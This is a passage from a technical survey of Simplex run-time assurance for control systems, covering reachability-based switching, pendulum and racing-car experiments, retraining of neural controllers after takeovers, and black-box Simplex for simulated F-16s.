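The least cautious rule follows directly from the induction. The module lets the untrusted controller act for one more period exactly when two conditions hold:

1. No state the system can reach during this period is inadmissible.
2. If the safety controller takes over at the end of the period, no state it can reach from then on is inadmissible.

If the module had exact reachable sets, it would switch only when necessary. But the second condition covers unlimited time, and the module must decide within milliseconds.

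One way around this is to simulate the safety controller from a grid of starting states in advance and store the results. Bak and colleagues calculate that, with 11 variables and 100 values for each, this would take 317 million years at a millionth of a second per simulation. A year of computing would cover about 17 values per variable. Either way, the states between the grid points would remain unchecked.

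Another way is to compute backwards from the inadmissible states. Bak and others did this in 2010 to stop an off-road vehicle from rolling over, and Bak and Tran later did it for ACAS Xu. This method covers all states, but the resulting set can have a complicated shape that is hard to store accurately. The calculation also has to allow for every command the untrusted controller might give.

### Combining the two rules

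*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2014), by Bak, Johnson, Marco Caccamo and Sha, combined the ellipsoid with a reachability computation that runs during operation. Johnson, Bak and colleagues (2016) published an extended version under the same title, which also appears in *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Johnson's final report on an Air Force project at the University of Texas at Arlington.

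The system may now leave the ellipsoid if the module can prove that the safety controller would bring it back. The untrusted controller may act for one more period if, for some length of time α:

1. the system stays admissible during the period;
2. it stays admissible for a further time α under the safety controller;
3. at the end of that time, it is certain to be inside the ellipsoid.

The first two conditions cover the time until the system returns to the ellipsoid, and the Lyapunov function covers all later times. The module therefore needs to compute reachable states only a short time ahead.

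In the one-variable example, suppose x = 0.6 and the untrusted controller sets u = −0.5. The ellipsoid rule would have switched long before this point. After 0.1 seconds x is 0.61, and the safety controller at full strength would then need about 0.25 seconds to bring it back to 0.5. A calculation covering a little more than 0.35 seconds is therefore enough to allow the command.

To choose α, the program runs a quick simulation of the safety controller and adds 20% to the time it takes to reach the ellipsoid. If this takes more than four seconds, the program treats the state as unrecoverable. A poor estimate can cause an unnecessary switch but not an unsafe decision, because the program still has to prove all three conditions.

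### Boxes with moving faces

The reachability tools of the time were too slow for a control loop and relied on large software libraries. The team wrote a small program in C instead, based on a method by Thao Dang and Oded Maler called face lifting. It encloses the possible states in a box, which has two faces for each variable, one at its lowest value and one at its highest. The user supplies a function that gives the smallest and largest rate of change of each variable within any box. The program then repeats the following steps:

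1. It estimates how far each face will move in one time step and marks out the region the face will pass through.
2. It finds the greatest outward speed anywhere in that region. If this is at least twice the previous estimate, or if a face that seemed to move inward could move outward, it marks out new regions and checks again.
3. It computes how soon any face could cross its region and advances all faces by that much time, each at its greatest outward speed.
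4. It checks that the old box, the new box and the space between them contain no inadmissible state.

No state can overtake the face in front of it, so the box always contains the whole reachable set.

For example, let dx/dt = −x, with x starting between 1 and 1.2. With a time step of 0.1, the lower face moves down at a speed of at most 1, to 0.9. The upper face moves down through the region between 1.2 and 1.08, where the speed is at least 1.08, so it reaches 1.092 or lower. The computed range is 0.9 to 1.092, while the true range is about 0.905 to 1.086. With two steps of 0.05, the computed range is 0.9025 to 1.089, and the error is about half as large.

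To meet its deadline, the program starts with a time step of about a tenth of the total time it has to cover. After each run, it halves the step and starts again, until it proves the command safe or runs out of time. Every completed run gives a sound result, and later runs only make it more accurate. If no run has proved the command safe by the deadline, the safety controller takes over.

Unlike a star set, a box cannot record how variables depend on each other, so its errors grow quickly over long periods. This matters less here because the program looks at most a few seconds ahead. Using boxes also lets the program avoid solving linear programs and run in a small, fixed amount of memory. Each run has a limited number of steps because every step covers at least half the chosen time.

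However, engineers designing safety-critical systems also need to know in advance how long each computation can take. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) adapted the algorithm so that one setting determines both its accuracy and the maximum number of steps. The program can then set the accuracy to fit the time left. The shortest running time they could guarantee on a small Infineon microprocessor was about 33 milliseconds.

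### Tests on a pendulum

The test system, which Seto and Sha had already used to demonstrate the ellipsoid method, is a cart on a track that balances a pendulum upright. Its four variables are the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The cart must stay within one metre of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the pendulum within 15 degrees of vertical. The motor can use at most 4.95 volts in either direction.

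In one example, the cart is 10 centimetres left of the centre and moving right at 0.85 m/s, with the pendulum upright. The safety controller's formula gives about 6.1 volts, more than the motor can use. V is 1.56, so the state is well outside the ellipsoid. The program nevertheless proved that the safety controller, limited to 4.95 volts, would bring the system back into the ellipsoid within 0.73 seconds.

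Johnson and colleagues tested a grid of 50,625 states, with 15 values for each variable. The ellipsoid contained 5,473 of them. The table shows the number of states the combined method proved recoverable, as a multiple of the number in the ellipsoid, for different limits on computing time per state.

| Computing time | Laptop | Small computer with a 1 GHz ARM processor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 2.09 | 1.41 |
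| 20 ms | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 100 ms | 2.31 | 1.98 |
| 1 s | 2.35 | 2.27 |
| 6 s | 2.36 | 2.32 |

The method is practical because most of the gain comes within the first few milliseconds on the laptop. Running it for six seconds proves only about 6% more states than running it for 20 milliseconds.

The summary of the 2014 paper describes the usable region as "227% larger" than before. In the extended paper, 227% means 2.27 times as large, an increase of 127%, and the summary correctly says "over twice as large".

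It is less clear how close the method comes to the best possible result. Johnson and colleagues consider it close to optimal and estimate the largest possible gain at 247%. But in their simulations, the system recovered from 25,767 states, 4.7 times as many as the ellipsoid contains. At 20 milliseconds, the method running on the laptop proved fewer than half of these states recoverable. The simulations may overstate the number of recoverable states, since Johnson and colleagues count a state as recoverable if the system settles down again and do not mention checking the limits along the way.

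The comparison also leaves out one advantage of the new method because it counts only the states from which the safety controller can recover and ignores the margin, which must be wider under the ellipsoid rule to allow for every possible command. But doubling the number of usable states does not mean that the untrusted controller will be in charge twice as often, since either rule will rarely intervene if that controller normally keeps the pendulum near the centre.

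The team also ran the program on an Arduino board with a 16 MHz processor and 2.5 KB of working memory. It worked, but was so slow that it would suit only systems that can wait seconds for a decision. Moving the program to the two small computers took about two weeks. The team also applied the reachability program to the pendulum's full nonlinear equations, and the computed sets again became smaller with more computing time. However, the team measured the gain over the ellipsoid only for the linear approximation.

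*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes online reachability as computationally demanding for small devices and stored sets as too cautious. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues combine the two approaches in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025). They compute a recoverable set in advance and enlarge it during operation, using reachability analysis only where the stored set is too small.

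### Where the guarantee can fail

The pendulum program finds the greatest and smallest rates of change in a box by computing them only at the corners. This is correct for a linear function, but the voltage limit bends the function, so the extremes may lie elsewhere in the box. In the one-variable example, dx/dt is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, where the controller has reached its limit. Checking only these corners would suggest that x never changes in between, but at x = 0.5 it is falling at 0.5 per second.

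The pendulum has the same kind of bend. The cart's acceleration increases with its speed below the voltage limit and decreases above it. If a box contains the bend, the acceleration inside it can therefore be higher than at any of its corners. The error shrinks with the box and may never have changed a result, but the method as published is not strictly sound. Bounding the linear part and the limited voltage separately would fix this but make the boxes somewhat larger.

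An inaccurate model is a more general danger. If the brakes of the car in the first example decelerate it at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the module still lets the car accelerate when it is 12 metres from the wall, but the car then needs 14.0 metres to stop and hits the wall. Even braking at once would take 12.5 metres. The reachability computation can allow for weak brakes if engineers know how weak they might be, but the module then has to prevent the car from accelerating when it is less than 14.0 metres from the wall. The team's model of the pendulum ignores static friction and simplifies the motor.

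Wrong measurements have the same effect. If a sensor shows 12 metres when the wall is 11 metres away, the module allows an acceleration after which the car needs 11.41 metres to stop. On the pendulum, sensors measure only the position and the angle, so the program estimates both speeds from successive readings and starts its computation from this one estimated state. It could instead start from a box that covers the possible measurement errors, but this would again lead to more switches.

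Simplex also needs a safety controller that works from every state the system is likely to encounter. Braking is enough for a car facing a wall, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause another accident. If the safety controller can handle only a few situations, the recoverable set is small and the untrusted controller is rarely in control. DARPA had a similar complaint about the backup systems in Assured Autonomy.

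Finally, the safety controller and the decision module have to run correctly in every control period. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. If all three programs share a computer, an operating system crash stops the safety controller too. Engineers can run the trusted parts on separate hardware or, as the 2017 paper proposes, design the system to restart in time to keep the plant safe.

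## Learned controllers supervised at run time

The untrusted controller in a Simplex design can be a neural network of any size. This is useful because, as Manganaris and colleagues observe, the complexity that makes learned robot controllers capable also makes them hard to trust.

### A racing car with four learned controllers

The Vanderbilt group tried this on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, a camera and a small Nvidia computer. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compared four learned controllers in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. Each controller set only the steering angle, while the target speed stayed constant.

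| Controller | Input | Form | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | camera images | convolutional network, 1.6 million parameters | imitation |
| Laser | 9 distances | two layers of 64 neurons | imitation |
| SAC | 9 distances | two layers of 64 neurons | reinforcement learning |
| ARS | 271 distances | a single matrix | reinforcement learning |

The two imitation networks were trained to copy a conventional program that keeps the car in the middle of the track. The other two controllers were trained with the learning algorithms SAC (soft actor-critic) and ARS (augmented random search), using a reward for progress around the track. All four were trained on a track without obstacles and for a speed of 1 m/s.

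The model of the car has four variables, namely its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v/0.45) tan δ.

Here δ is the steering angle and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. A fourth equation describes how the speed responds to the throttle. Musau and colleagues fitted its constants to recorded data, separately for the simulator and the real car.

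The controllers issue a command every 50 milliseconds, and the decision module has 25 milliseconds to check it. The module uses the program from the pendulum study to compute boxes that contain every state the car could reach in the next second if it held the command. If no box touches a wall or an obstacle, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, the program recomputes the boxes with smaller time steps.

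If the contact remains, a safety controller takes over and steers towards gaps between obstacles. The learned controller regains control once its commands have been safe for 25 consecutive periods (1.25 seconds).

### Why the network does not matter

The equations include the steering angle but not its source, so the calculation is the same whether the camera network or the ARS matrix commands 10 degrees. On the real car, the check took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average for all four controllers. A proof in advance would have to account for how the camera network responds to every possible image, which the taxiway study could only approximate with a second network.

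The drawback is that the program doesn't account for the controller's next commands. It assumes that the car holds its steering angle for a whole second, although the controller can correct it 20 times in that second. At 1 m/s and a steering angle of 30 degrees, the equations move the car 56 centimetres sideways in a second. Most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, so the program would predict a collision even for a car in the middle.

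The Simplex rule from the previous section applies the command for only one period and then lets the safety controller act. This rule would usually allow more commands, but it needs a safety controller whose behaviour the program can predict, and Musau and colleagues had not verified theirs. They acknowledge that the car can therefore pass the check and still enter a state where a collision is unavoidable.

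### Simulated and real laps

Musau and colleagues placed six traffic cones at random in the simulator and gave the program the cones' positions. They ran 1,440 simulations of up to a minute each, including some on an empty track. The car collided in 93 of them, or 6.5%.

Fifty-three of these collisions occurred with the two imitation networks at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed. If Musau and colleagues divided the runs evenly among their settings, more than a fifth of these networks' runs at that speed ended in a collision. Looking more than one second ahead eliminated these collisions.

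The table shows the percentage of time for which the learned controller was in charge.

| Controller | Cones, 0.5 m/s | Cones, 1 m/s | Cones, 1.5 m/s | Empty simulated track, 1 m/s | Real car, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 78 | 54 | 38 | 79 | 10 |
| Laser | 83 | 61 | 33 | 95 | 14 |
| SAC | 43 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| ARS | 67 | 46 | 27 | 50 | 24 |

SAC drove only 11% of the time on the empty track, where it was trained. It had learned to go round as fast as possible and took the corners aggressively. The rule for returning control also lowers these figures. Each takeover lasts at least 1.25 seconds, so one rejected command per second stops a network from driving at all.

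The real car completed 80 runs without a collision on a track without obstacles. Across all settings, the learned controllers drove the car only 9% to 26% of the time, so the result mostly shows that the safety controller can drive round an empty track. Musau and colleagues attribute the many takeovers mainly to the narrow track and partly to differences between the simulator and the real world. They report no runs without supervision, so it is unclear how many collisions the supervision prevented.

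With 25 milliseconds per check, the program missed at most 0.07% of its deadlines on average in any setting, even without an operating system designed for strict deadlines.

### Retraining after a takeover

In the original Simplex design, a controller that made an unsafe decision stayed switched off until someone turned it on again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the takeover to improve the network instead:

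1. The safety controller drives, while the network continues to propose commands that the plant does not carry out.
2. A simulation computes where each proposal would have led one step later.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network, with a large penalty for any proposal that would have led to an unrecoverable state.
4. The network gets control back when the plant is well away from the states that trigger a takeover, or when a simulation predicts no takeover in the near future.

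The safety argument does not depend on whether the retraining works, because the decision module still checks every command. A proof completed in advance would no longer apply after the first update.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that drives to a target between 12 round obstacles. Its safety controller brakes at 1.6 m/s², so at speed v the nearest obstacle must be at least

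0.21 + v²/3.2 metres

away. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s this is 0.41 metres. The network gets control back at 0.81 metres.

The safety controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the old and new networks from the same 1,000 starting points, without supervision. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on situations that the rover encounters. However, the obstacles never moved, so these figures are weak evidence of how the network would perform elsewhere.

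The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early. The safety controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. It switches off the insulin pump, which can let blood sugar rise too far, so the guarantee only covers blood sugar that is too low.

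In a third experiment, with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training under supervision. In the first, the safety controller's command replaced every unrecoverable command, both in the simulation and in the training data. The networks therefore never learned the consequences of unrecoverable commands, and they issued one in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. In the second, unrecoverable commands stayed in the training data with a penalty, and the networks issued none in 1,000 runs.

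### Taking the filter away

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), from Vanderbilt, Parallax Advanced Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory, examined this effect on a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers under different conditions and tested each with and without its safety filter, meaning any program that replaces or adjusts unsafe commands.

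One task was to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions. The permitted speed falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to little more than 0.2 m/s near the dock. The table shows results for one learning algorithm (PPO) and a Simplex filter with a set of safe states fixed in advance. Each row averages ten networks.

| Training | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Speed violations per run without filter |
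|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for takeovers | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, network learns the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 18 |

In the third row, removing the filter hardly changed the success rate, but the networks then exceeded the speed limit in about two thirds of all time steps. They had learned to dock but not to obey the limit, because the filter had always enforced it. Networks that also received a penalty for each takeover broke the limit about once per run. The networks in the last row failed within about 18 steps and exceeded the limit in nearly all of those steps.

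Hamilton and colleagues found that networks sometimes become dependent on the filter. The effect varies with the task, the filter and chance. When the filter simulated the safety controller instead of using a fixed set, networks trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. In three dimensions, the figures were 50% and 44%.

They found that training without a filter but with a penalty for violations was the most effective method overall. However, the network has to commit violations during training to learn to avoid them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft. For training that must stay safe throughout, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the network when the filter takes over.

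*Learning When to Act* (2026) also combines the two. Its network chooses both a command and how long to hold it, so that it can communicate with the plant less often. Without the filter and its penalty, the average interval between commands for a pole on a cart fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds. The experiment removed both at once, so it does not show which mattered more.

### A safety controller that may be wrong

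Simplex normally requires a verified safety controller, which is hard to build for a complicated plant. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. In their design, from Bak's department at Stony Brook, the decision module always stores a complete plan that it has already checked. In each period:

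1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller, which nobody has verified either, extends the command to a full plan, such as "accelerate for one period, then brake until the car stops".
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plant stays safe to the end and for all time afterwards, this plan replaces the stored one.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command.

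The car from the previous section has room to accelerate towards a wall for one period but not for two. The module accepts the plan to accelerate once and then brake, and stores it. One period later, it rejects a plan to accelerate again and continues with the stored plan, which now consists only of braking. If a faulty backup controller produced a plan to coast towards the wall, the module would reject that too.

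By the same reasoning, the module always has a safe plan as long as it starts with one and accepts only safe plans. If a check takes too long, the module follows the old plan. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the untrusted controller keeps control at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

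Black-box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s that fly towards each other from points on a circle. The backup controller applies the public ACAS Xu networks to every pair of aircraft. In the initial plan, every aircraft flies in circles forever. With three aircraft controlled by the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. Under black-box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

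The collisions that Bak and Tran later found in the ACAS Xu networks would therefore not rule the networks out as a backup controller, provided the simulation is accurate. The check simulates each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds, but the system needs a decision every two seconds. With a processor core for each aircraft, it would take just over one second.

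A single simulation is also enough only if nothing disturbs the aircraft. In a test with seven simple robots, Mehmood and colleagues accounted for sensor errors or disturbances by computing reachable sets with zonotopes, which took about two milliseconds. Doing the same for 15 F-16s, whose nonlinear equations have 240 variables, would be far harder.

### When the safety controller drives most of the time

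One objection to run-time supervision is that a learned controller is of little use if the safety controller constantly takes over. On the real racing car, the safety controller drove about three quarters of the time or more. The network can be part of the cause. In the docking study, networks trained with a filter but no penalty triggered the filter in about 70% of time steps, and adding the penalty reduced this to about one step per run. Retraining also addresses this cause, but neither the penalty nor retraining would help much on a track so narrow that the check rejects reasonable commands.

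Takeovers can also create hazards. In the racing study, a takeover gives control of the car to an unverified safety controller, possibly too late to avoid a crash. All 93 collisions in the simulator happened under supervision, although it is unclear how many followed a takeover. Musau and colleagues use the 1.25-second wait to reduce the instability that rapid switching can cause, but the wait also lengthens every takeover.

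One response is to intervene later and less, as black-box Simplex does. When four F-16s crossed the circle, the ACAS Xu networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, which allowed much straighter paths. But intervening late leaves less distance to absorb an error in the model. In the test with 15 aircraft, the closest pair was six inches farther apart than required.

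Another approach is to learn which states are recoverable. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a network to estimate this for a seven-variable model of the same type of racing car. A filter then changes the commands of an imitation-trained controller only as much as safety requires. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) learns a similar estimate from 20 simulated tracks in about an hour, for speeds of up to 10 m/s. After further training, the estimate also worked on a small real car on a track not used in training, although the car relied on external cameras to find its position.

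These filters can handle much higher speeds than the 1.5 m/s in the Vanderbilt study, but their decision module relies on a neural network of its own. If that network wrongly classifies a state as recoverable, the filter can allow a command that leads to a collision, so the network's estimate needs verification.

### Proof in advance or supervision at run time

Both approaches depend on an accurate model of the plant and correct information about its surroundings. The racing car's program had the positions of the cones, but if someone had moved a cone after the start, the program would have kept checking for collisions at the old position. A proof completed before the run would have relied on the old position too.

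A proof in advance must also cover the network and every starting state of interest. This limits such proofs to small controllers, with at most about a thousand neurons in the ARCH competition, and often to a few seconds of movement. A finished proof needs no computation while the controller runs. The racing car's check worked with 1.6 million parameters, but it had to run 20 times a second for as long as the car drove. At about ten milliseconds per check, it occupied a processor core for a fifth of the time.

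The proof and the run-time check also miss different failures. The proof for the braking car does not cover a start outside the analysed speeds and distances, or a network retrained after the proof was done. A run-time check covers both cases, but it detects a bad controller only once the controller is already driving. It also cannot guarantee that the system completes its task. A rover can satisfy the safety rule by braking in front of every obstacle and still never reach its target.

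Engineers can verify the safety controller before deployment, which is where Simplex most depends on proof. This controller can be small and simple, which suits tools such as NNV, while the run-time check supervises the large network. Musau and colleagues left a verified safety controller for the racing car to future work.
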